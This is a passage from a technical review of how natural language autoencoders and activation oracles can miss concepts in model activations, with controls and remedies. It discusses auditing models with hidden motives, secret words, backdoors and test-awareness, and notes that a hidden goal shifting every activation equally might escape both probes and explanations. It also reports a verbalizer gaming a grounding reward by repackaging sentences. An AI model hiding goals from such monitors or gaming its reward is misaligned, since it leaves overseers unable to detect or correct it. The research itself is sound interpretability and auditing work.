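A verbalizer can also guess a concept from its own knowledge of the topic. To measure this, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food. In the original set, the attributes fit the associations of each person's name. A second set shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and invented attributes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews of these people but didn't teach the verbalizers any of the facts. The results for country of origin with Llama were:

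| | Original | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

LIT was mostly right when guessing from the name would have given the right answer, and almost always wrong otherwise. When the verbalizers received activations from a target model trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

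The low scores don't prove a readout gap, because the activations the verbalizers received may not have encoded the invented facts, even though Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned them. In a follow-up with 200 invented people and at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes.

They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The activations therefore couldn't have supplied the facts, yet LIT's accuracy averaged 27% across the six attributes. In the follow-up, where the target had learned the facts too, the average was 24%, although the two tests may not have covered the same people. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses from a short list of values.

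These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and methods older than NLAs, but an NLA can have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for the version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive sometimes named the fictional Oxford study behind that motive, although the study was absent from the NLA's training data. Both parts of the NLA started as copies of that same model, so, as the researchers note, their weights already contained implicit knowledge of the study. A verbalizer copied from the model before the model learned about the study couldn't have had the name in its weights.

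Running the verbalizer without an activation shows what it can produce from its own weights. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen3-32B was hiding information about subjects such as the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square, which the model has learned about but answers falsely or refuses to discuss. The oracle revealed censored facts, but it was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. On some prompts it revealed them more readily without activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well as the oracle or better. The test used only three prompts, but it shows that a correct answer about hidden knowledge can come from the oracle's own weights.

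A verbalizer always receives an activation during training, so it may behave oddly in a control that omits one. Giving it an activation from a different input avoids this problem. If the explanation barely changes, the activation had little influence on it. For instance, when Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept naming 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

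As with lucky mentions, the other input has to share the topic. Exam questions from ordinary students, unlike cooking recipes, give the verbalizer the same reason to guess that the model suspects a test.

### Answers suggested by the question

The wording of a question can also give an oracle hints. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had oracles explain why a model gave a deliberately poor answer to a risky request. "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" contains the reason, unlike "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Rewordings like this shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. A question can also prompt an elaborate false answer. When the request was about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up story about choosing a memorable brand name.

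The telltale sign is an oracle that agrees with the question when the concept is absent. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether a model was missing information, and the oracle said it was in 59% of cases where the problem was complete. The answers to one wording therefore mean little until the tester has asked the same question about activations without the concept:

| | Leading question | Neutral question |
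|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the concept is present | 70% | 40% |
| "Yes" when the concept is absent | 60% | 15% |
| Guess-corrected mention rate | 25% | 29% |

In this invented example, the leading question appears to cut omissions from 60% to 30%, but the oracle is slightly worse at telling the two groups apart. The tester should choose several wordings before seeing results and report how much the results vary between them. At least one wording should name a plausible alternative reason, such as "Did the assistant answer this way to save time?" An oracle that says yes to both reasons is probably taking its answer from the wording of the question.

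An NLA always receives the same prompt, so this confound doesn't affect its text. It can still affect the scoring, because a judge told to look for "moon" may accept a hint that wouldn't have led a reader to guess the word.

### Drifting from a related word

A verbalizer may correctly read one concept and then name another that often accompanies it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence from Patchscopes that familiar word associations can override the information in an activation. If the target concept is often associated with the one the activation encodes, naming it through association looks like a successful reading.

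Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for this with analogies. They recorded activations for 905 words and combined them in threes, as in

$$h = h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman})$$

If the arithmetic "king" − "man" + "woman" works in activation space, the combined vector should represent "queen". The released NLAs for four models generated explanations for 30,176 such vectors. When the activations came from the words' own positions, the explanations named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. But the verbalizer could have read "woman" or "king" from the vector and produced "queen" by association.

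To check this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues first looked only at explanations that mention neither of the added words. These named the target even more often, 91% to 95% of the time, so the verbalizer doesn't have to write down a related word first. This control doesn't rule out that the verbalizer makes the same association without writing the intermediate word.

The second control is more direct. It keeps only the analogies where none of the NLA's explanations of the activation for "woman" alone mentioned the target. The combined vectors still produced the target word 77% to 82% of the time, so drift from "woman" explains little of the result at this position. At later positions in the prompt, the three smaller models' mentions of the target depended partly on the related word, and only Llama-3.3-70B passed both controls.

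For an omission test, the equivalent is to explain activations that encode only the related concept and count how often the target concept appears.

### Exact and vague claims

Two explanations can have the same number of tokens and claims but differ in how much each claim rules out. For example, an oracle's answer that the model is uncertain about its calculations would fit most mathematics problems. A lenient judge might accept that answer as a mention of many different errors, but count a more exact answer that names the wrong step as an omission. Exact claims are also more likely to be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about a text's general theme were true more often than its claims about particular details.

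Attempts to improve accuracy can change specificity. Bazzani and Mossing's judge gave almost no credit for vague statements during the final 50 iterations of training, but a vagueness rating still rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6. Conversely, Bauer and colleagues' new training questions made the oracle less vague but at first increased its hallucinations, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that could be wrong.

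The remedy is to compare the concept with an equally specific rival. In this invented example, two explainers, one of them vague, each write ten claims. The concept is that the model suspects a safety test, and the rival is that it suspects a benchmark of its abilities. The vague explainer often writes that the prompt seems artificial, and the judge accepts this as a mention of the concept.

| | Vague explainer | Exact explainer |
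|---|---|---|
| Mentions when the model suspects a safety test | 60% | 25% |
| Mentions for ordinary text | 10% | 2% |
| Corrected rate against ordinary text | 56% | 23% |
| Mentions when the model suspects a benchmark | 60% | 3% |
| Corrected rate against the rival | 0% | 23% |

The comparison with ordinary text favours the vague explainer, because most safety-test prompts seem artificial. Only the comparison with the rival shows that the vague explainer's explanations never distinguish a safety test from a benchmark. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the audit, and the tester should decide whether it does before comparing the explainers.

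A good rival belongs to the same category as the concept and is about as rare and as likely given the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such rivals to study an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In five transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so a general habit of mentioning languages can't explain the result. Denamganaï applies the same principle to whole explanations, using a line-up of rival accounts.

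### Swapping the activation

A tester can remove several confounds at once by keeping the question and candidate answers fixed and changing only the activation. Let $s(c,h)$ be the score that a method gives to candidate $c$ for activation $h$, such as the logarithm of the probability that an oracle gives to that answer. For two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ that encode concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ respectively, the tester computes

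$$D = \big[s(c_1,h_1)-s(c_2,h_1)\big]-\big[s(c_1,h_2)-s(c_2,h_2)\big]$$

If an oracle prefers "moon" to "ship" by the same amount whatever activation it receives, the two brackets are equal and $D$ is 0. A positive $D$ means its preference shifts towards the concept the activation encodes.

Gong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Concept Lens, a method that proposes phrases such as "black hole" and ranks them by how well they match an activation. The step that proposes phrases has access to the source text, so it could succeed through text inversion or guessing. To test the ranking separately, they kept the candidate phrases the same and replaced the activation with one from a paired text. The ranking shifted towards the concept in that text. In another comparison, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere.

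These swaps rule out a fixed preference for one candidate, but they don't rule out text inversion, because the contexts were different and an activation can carry information about its context. Ruling out text inversion requires two activations that come from the same text but encode different concepts.

Secret-word models make it possible to isolate the effect of the activations. In the token study by Torrielli and colleagues, models with different secret words received the same prompts. At positions where the text was identical, the model's own word appeared in the explanations 12% to 25% of the time, and another model's word appeared at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbalizer were the same, so the difference must come from the activations. The verbalizer could still produce the word by association, since a model might represent the night sky and the verbalizer might turn that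 into "moon".

Weak steering gives a similar comparison. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a pirate direction to a model's activations, which left its output almost unchanged. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read the output did not. The oracle was therefore using information from the activations that the text barely revealed.

Jakkli and colleagues got the opposite result with naturally occurring differences. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", from answers to logic and mathematics problems, and inserted the same tokens into answers to versions of the problems that lacked key information. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing. They conclude that the oracle may rely largely on surface cues. But they report no probe for these activations, so it is also possible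 that activations at such neutral words don't encode whether information is missing.

### Choosing controls

If a tester can fine-tune or steer the target model, the best control is to compare two internal states on the same text, with the same question and equally specific candidates. This is rarely possible for concepts that arise naturally. The tester then needs to compare the verbalizer with a reader that sees the full text and has similar abilities and training, and also needs activations from other texts on the same topic. Some concepts will fail the comparison with the reader because the text makes them obvious. An explanation that mentions such a concept still conveys it, but the mention is little evidence of whether the verbalizer could report a concept that the text doesn't reveal.

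In the table, "yes" means that the control removes the confound or allows the tester to measure it:

| Confound | Length matching | Text-only reader | No activation | Another input's activation | Swapped states, fixed candidates | Equally specific rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance mentions from extra claims | Yes | No | No | Yes, at the same length | Yes | No |
| Text inversion | No | Yes, with the full text | No | No | Only if the text is the same | No |
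| Prior knowledge | No | Yes, if it knows as much as the verbalizer | Only if the question gives the topic | Yes, if the topic is the same | Yes, if the topic is the same | Only if equally likely given the topic |
| Cueing by the question | No | No | Yes | Yes, with the same question | Yes | Yes, if the question names the rival |
| Association | No | No | No | Yes, if it encodes only the related concept | Only if both states encode the related concept | Only if equally close to the related concept |
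| Differences in specificity | No | No | No | Only if it encodes a rival | Only if the candidates are equally specific | Yes |

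## Finding the cause of an omission and reducing it

An omission that remains after these controls can have several causes, and the remedy for one may not help with another. For example, more training can't reveal a concept that the activation never held, and it can make the explanations drop a concept that doesn't help reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing list three causes (the activation doesn't store the concept, training doesn't reward stating it, or there was too little training). Other experiments suggest two more: content that is the same in every activation earns no reward, and a verbalizer can lose content while writing even though its internal state holds it.

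### What training curves show

Bazzani and Mossing trained four versions of their NLA for Qwen3-8B and scored them over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the scores diverged:

| What the explanation should reveal | Score after iteration 100 | Suggested cause of the remaining omissions |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word or an injected concept | Rises for most of training | Not yet learned |
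| The method behind a mathematics answer, or the period of a book | Falls | Not rewarded |
| Whether a hint changed the answer, or a blogger's age | Stays flat | Not in the activation |

The target model doesn't change while the NLA trains, so a mention at one checkpoint can help explain an omission at another. If the NLA mentions a book's period from an activation at iteration 100 but not from the same activation at iteration 500, the activation still encodes the period, and the later omission is a readout gap. The same reasoning applies to an earlier omission if the NLA mentions the period only at the later checkpoint. This check doesn't require a probe, but the tester has to measure false mentions at each checkpoint, because the correct mentions may have been guesses.

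The curves don't show why a score fell. Details that help reconstruction may have replaced the ones an auditor wants, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declines steadily during training, so a judge may have more trouble understanding the later explanations. In the mathematics test, the judge accepts any plausible method for the problem, whether or not Qwen used it, so a lower score could also mean that the explanations contain fewer lucky guesses.

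### Whether the activation contains the concept

A flat curve is weak evidence that the information is absent from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing support this explanation for hints by citing *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, 2026). That study found that several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. But all of these tools could have missed information that was there. A probe on the same activations is a more direct check.

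Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, ran this check on a similar question with two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The target model answered opinion-survey questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a sentence claiming that most people had chosen option C. A case counted as swayed if the pressure moved the answer to the suggested option. The NLA then explained the activation at the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure. Sood's judge model had failed a control, so a simple classifier based on the words in the explanation predicted whether the case was swayed. These are the AUROC scores for two kinds of pressure:

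| Prediction based on | A person's stated preference | A claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

From the explanations, the classifier could identify the model's answer almost perfectly (at least 0.98) and often the direction of the pressure (0.81 or more). But the explanations were no better than the answer alone for determining whether the pressure had worked. When the pressure was a claimed majority, the probe did much better, so the activation held relevant information that the explanation left out.

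This result casts doubt on the idea that activations generally lack such information, but it may not apply to Bazzani and Mossing's hints. They tested a different model, on questions with correct answers, and don't report using a probe. Sood's probe may also have detected how unsure the model was about a question. That would predict whether pressure could sway the model, even if the activations didn't represent that it had been swayed. Predictions from the question text alone reached 0.614 for the claimed majority, so the model does seem easier to sway on some questions than on others. A stricter probe test would match swayed and unswayed cases on how confident the model was without the pressure.

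### Concepts at other layers

The concept may be missing from one layer and present at another. A standard NLA reads only one layer, so it doesn't cover what the others encode, as Šekrst and Geld point out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs at different layers to study the version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The NLA that mentioned reward-model terms read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for biases in reward models. It mentioned them most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The NLAs that named only individual biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, read a layer two-thirds of the way through.

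The earlier work had also found no reward-model features at later layers, so the later NLAs may have been right to leave the concept out. But the choice of layer determined whether an auditor could find the motive. The same researchers trained the NLAs for their main evaluations two-thirds of the way through the model, where an auditor would have seen the symptoms but not the motive. With the middle-layer NLA, automated auditors could identify the motive without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text at the middle layer revealed only individual biases.

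A middle layer isn't always better. Dingeto's vocabulary readout worked best near the end of Qwen2.5-7B. But it still missed about nine in ten of the facts that the NLA got wrong, so choosing another layer would probably recover only a few of them.

To check for this cause, a tester can run one probe per layer, or give the existing verbalizer activations from other layers. The second option is easier but less reliable, because the verbalizer was trained on activations from only one layer. If it mentions the concept more often than chance would explain when given activations from an earlier layer, the model represents the concept there. But the verbalizer may fail to mention a concept that is present because it can't interpret that layer's activations.

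### Concepts that earn no reward

If a probe finds the concept and the explanation still omits it, the tester can check whether mentioning it would have increased the verbalizer's reward. Sood checked this by appending one of three sentences to each of 200 explanations per NLA: a true statement about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model, the opposite statement, or an unrelated sentence of similar length. The reconstructor did no better with the true statement than with the false one, and worse with either than with the unrelated sentence. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether the user's opinion had swayed the model.

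That conclusion fits the data but is stronger than the test supports, because the reconstructor may never have learned to use such statements. Sood also reports no append test for claimed majorities, where the large readout gap appeared. The test used a dataset of user opinions, where the explanations already predicted swaying well (0.83 to 0.92) and the probe's advantage was under 0.1.

As a better test, Sood proposes retraining the NLA in future work with an extra reward for reporting whether the pressure changed the answer. If the mention rate then rose on new questions while false mentions stayed rare, the missing reward probably caused the omission. A control NLA should get the same amount of extra training without the new reward, because more training alone could raise the mention rate.

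Denamganaï cites a similar gap in Slava Chalnev's related method. Its explanations retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

### Content that never varies

Mentioning a concept that is equally present in every activation can't increase the reward. The reconstructor ends with a learned constant vector, which can supply the concept whatever the explanation contains. FVE also doesn't measure the concept, because the mean activation already includes it.

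This probably explains why reinforcement learning removed the fixed sentence about destroying Carthage within 100 iterations. A sentence at the end is easy to cut, so the experimenters also had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the warm-start summaries themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations, 0.6% after 200, and 2 of 1,000 at the end of training. Neither of those two expressed affection for Carthage, and one was about Carthage College. The experimenters suspect that the metaphors disappeared because plain wording conveys the same information in fewer tokens.

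This is reassuring about bias from the warm start, since Qwen presumably has no bias about Carthage. It is less reassuring if a model has a hidden goal that shifts every activation by the same amount. Stating the goal would use up tokens without improving any reconstruction, so training would favour leaving it out. An ordinary probe couldn't reveal the goal either, because every activation from the model would include the shift, leaving no negative examples. The hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 was easier to find, perhaps because its representation varied between tokens.

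To find content that is the same for every prompt, an auditor needs a second model for comparison. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtract the original model's activation from that of a version fine-tuned to hide a secret word, and have an NLA explain the difference. The subtraction removes much of what the two models share and leaves what fine-tuning added, including constant content. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery of the word, including for models not used in that training. The method requires the original model and can't reveal a goal that the two models share.

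### Concepts the verbalizer hasn't learned to report

If a concept's score is still rising when training stops, the obvious remedy is to train longer, but this takes a lot of compute, and the scores for other concepts may fall as training continues. A tester interested in both secret words and the period of a book may find that no single checkpoint is best for both, and could use two.

A verbalizer may also fail to learn because of how the activation is fed into it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer is sensitive to the constant that scales the activation. To choose the constant, they compare two short supervised training runs, one on the correct summaries and one on shuffled summaries. They pick the value that gives the correct summaries the largest advantage in final loss, since that advantage has to come from information in the activation. In informal tests, replacing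 the constant with a learned affine map brought a small improvement.

An explanation may also omit a concept because the verbalizer was trained on a different model from the one being audited. Auditors often have a fine-tuned model and a verbalizer trained on the original. Torrielli and colleagues used NLAs this way on secret-word models because, they argue, training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. The original verbalizers reported the secret words at some tokens, so the mismatch didn't prevent readout altogether, but it may account for some of the omissions.

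### Losses in writing

A verbalizer's internal state can encode a concept that its explanation leaves out. Dingeto tested this with a version of Pythia-160M trained to keep 64 common words decodable from its activations. Dingeto rebuilt the verbalizer so that each activation entered as six tokens instead of one, and trained a small classifier to identify which of the 64 words had occurred in the last 64 tokens of the source text. The classifier's input was the verbalizer's state just before it began to generate the explanation.

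A classifier could read the words from that state with a score of 0.79 to 0.81, but only 56% to 63% of the words the verbalizer then wrote were correct. When the activations came from an ordinary Pythia-160M, the same kind of classifier scored 0.03, so the information came from the target model's activations and not from the classifier. A verbalizer six times larger, a direct reward for true statements and explicit training on absent words all failed to close the gap.

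The 56% to 63% measures false mentions, not omissions, but the two are connected because a verbalizer can usually avoid false words by writing fewer words, which leaves out more true ones. When Dingeto varied how confident the verbalizer had to be before stating a word, its precision was always lower than the classifier's at the same share of words found. Dingeto suggests that turning many overlapping features into a sequence of words itself reduces accuracy. The experiment used one small target model and a fixed list of words, so it is weak evidence of how large that reduction would be for a free-form description by a frontier model.

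A tester can check where a concept was lost by fitting one probe to the target's activation and another to the verbalizer's internal state before it writes. If only the first probe finds the concept, the verbalizer didn't pick it up from the activation. If both find it, the verbalizer picked it up but left it out of the explanation. This second failure appears to have occurred in the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that represented a secret word internally but didn't name it.

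### Information that may be unverbalizable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the speculative concern that some information may be impossible to put into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a behaviour switched on by a hidden trigger in the input. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it could inherit this inability. They are unsure whether an NLA would find such information, but say that this hasn't seemed to be a barrier in their audits. Audits are poor evidence on this point because nobody knows what the explanations missed.

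"Unverbalizable" can mean that no short English phrase describes the information, or that a particular verbalizer can't produce the phrase. Secret words clearly fit the second meaning, since each has a name. A tester who tried only the oracles that usually failed to name them might have concluded that the words were unverbalizable, but the oracle trained on the unmodified model named most of them.

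A reasonable way to test whether a concept can be put into words is to fine-tune the verbalizer on a few hundred labelled activations and then try it on new texts. If its explanations now mention the concept when it is present and rarely when it is absent, the concept was verbalizable. If the verbalizer fails where a probe succeeds, the information may be impossible to put into words. Even repeated failures can't prove this, though, because another architecture or more examples might still work.

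### Reading more layers and positions

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce omissions by giving the verbalizer activations from more layers. Their multilayer NLA receives 28 vectors at one token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The multilayer NLA reported secret words more often in the six models where the baseline had read them better from an early layer. It was also more sensitive to injected concepts, which is expected because the injection is at layer 12 and the new NLA reads that layer directly. On the other tests it did about as well as the baseline or better.

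Adding layers to the input doesn't change what training rewards. If a concept at layer 12 doesn't help the reconstructor rebuild layer 24, an explanation still gets no reward for mentioning it. Making the reconstructor rebuild five layers should help, but neither of the two ways tried brought a clear benefit.

To include earlier positions, they added one more input vector, a weighted average over all earlier activations at layer 24:

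$$p(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\tau\,\hat q\,\hat K^{\top}\right)V$$

Here $\hat q$ is the current activation scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a learned number. Each row of $\hat K$ and $V$ is a learned linear transformation of an earlier activation, and the rows of $\hat K$ are also scaled to length 1. Earlier positions that match the current one get more weight. This version was better at revealing a book's period and about the same on everything else, which makes sense because clues about period are spread across a text.

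Both changes require training a new NLA and make an explanation harder to trace, since a claim could come from any of 28 layers or any earlier token. The test for omission also has to change, because if it still probes for the concept only at layer 24 and one token, a correct mention that comes from layer 12 will look false.

A different kind of pooling reduces cost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to skip parts of it. Bazzani and Mossing instead average the activations over a window of $w$ tokens and explain the average:

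$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\|h(t-i)\|}$$

With $w = 16$, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 625 explanations. Whether averaging 16 activations hides a concept depends on how many of those tokens the concept is present at. If the rest of each activation is independent noise, averaging reduces the noise to a quarter of its strength. A concept present at all 16 tokens keeps its strength, so it becomes four times stronger relative to the noise, but a concept present at only one token falls to a sixteenth of its strength, so it becomes a quarter as strong relative to the noise.

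Mentions of a secret word, which are concentrated at the start of the reply, became rarer as the window grew. Signs that Qwen had made up a fact became more common until the window was longer than the invented passage. Training the NLA on windows of several lengths reduced the losses for secret words and injected concepts, with little change on most tests when the NLA read a single token.

### Rewarding true claims

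Factuality rewards address false mentions, and their effect on omissions depends on which claims the judge can check. In the final 50 iterations, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the source text and with four continuations sampled from that text. The judge gave a score $s$ from 1 to 9, which changed the reward as follows:

$$r' = r + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

They set $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half the variation in the reward. Accuracy rose, and the only clear loss was that the NLA's explanations mentioned injected concepts less often.

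That loss matters for auditing. An injected concept isn't in the text, so an NLA that has learned to write only what fits the text will tend to leave it out, and the same could happen to a suspicion that the model never expresses. Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score because nobody can check them. But they still take up tokens, and the NLA can score higher by using those tokens for claims the judge can verify. Results on the other tests didn't get noticeably worse, so a short phase seems acceptable if the tester measures injected concepts before and after it. A long phase leads to the vague, hedged text described earlier.

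Dingeto tried to reward grounding instead, so that the reconstruction would depend more on each claim. Two training methods raised the reward, but an independent audit showed no real change in the share of grounded claims, which was 2.1% before training, 2.5% with one method and 2.0% with the other. The verbalizer had learned to improve its score by merging and repackaging sentences. Using a truth judge to choose the best of five explanations did little better, reducing false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%. Selection can't help much when good explanations are rare among the samples, so it would also do little for a concept that the verbalizer almost never mentions.

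### Asking a direct question

If an oracle for the target model already exists, the easiest remedy is to ask it directly about the concept. This can help when the verbalizer detects the concept but tends to write about something else, provided the tester controls for leading questions. Asking can't recover a concept that the activation lacks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four stages of NLA training and turned them into oracles, which answer questions about an activation. All of them did better than a copy of the target model that got only the question training. But more reinforcement learning on reconstruction didn't reliably produce a better oracle, and the warm-start verbalizer sometimes beat the later ones. A simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the preceding text, was often as good and took less compute.

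The main limitation is that the auditor has to think of the question. Reading open-ended explanations first can give the auditor questions, but not about concepts that those explanations omit. Asking a fixed list of questions about known risks for every transcript partly addresses this.

### Training the target model to be readable

All of these remedies leave the target model as it is. Dingeto proposes changing it, with a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). During training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen content from the model's activations at one layer, and their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

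$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much readability counts compared with predicting text. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto measures success with new probes, because the model and the original classifiers could adapt to each other.

In the synthetic stories, this let new probes read all the chosen facts and new verbalizers state them correctly nearly 100% of the time. On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, but the verbalizer improved much less. It left out 71% of the chosen words that were present in the recent text, compared with 93% for the ordinary model. With a more heavily trained verbalizer, the figures were 53% and 96%. Some of this improvement comes from closing storage gaps, since the ordinary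 model's activations held less information about these words.

For 64 words, the method raised the language-modelling loss by 0.010 nats (about 1% in perplexity), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15% to 22%). An early version for 512 words failed, but training showed no sign of this because the classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". Only the new probes showed that the words weren't readable. Giving rare words more weight in the loss fixed the problem.

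The benefit also mostly disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training without the classifiers. At the start, a new probe could identify the word eight positions back 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the ordinary model's 14%. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step kept it at 89%. A developer would therefore have to maintain readability through every later stage of training, and an outside auditor with a finished model can't use the method.

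RECAP protects only the chosen content. On words outside the list, a probe was no better at catching false claims about the RECAP model than about the ordinary one. In the synthetic models, choosing some facts reduced the decodability of the others from 21–27% to 10–15%, though this didn't happen on Pythia-160M. If it did happen in a larger model, fixing a readout gap for the listed concepts could cause storage gaps for the rest.

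Dingeto instead trained the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions, so that the explanations would fit them better. This erased content that probes could previously decode, without affecting how well the model predicted text. A tester who measured only the agreement between activation and explanation would see an improvement, because the concepts omitted from the explanation would no longer be in the activation either.

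RECAP also needs a correct label for every training example. Labels are easy to get for words in a text, but nobody can observe whether a model suspects a test. A developer could label prompts by whether they come from a test, but the classifiers would then train the model to recognise tests, which the developers of safety tests are trying to avoid.
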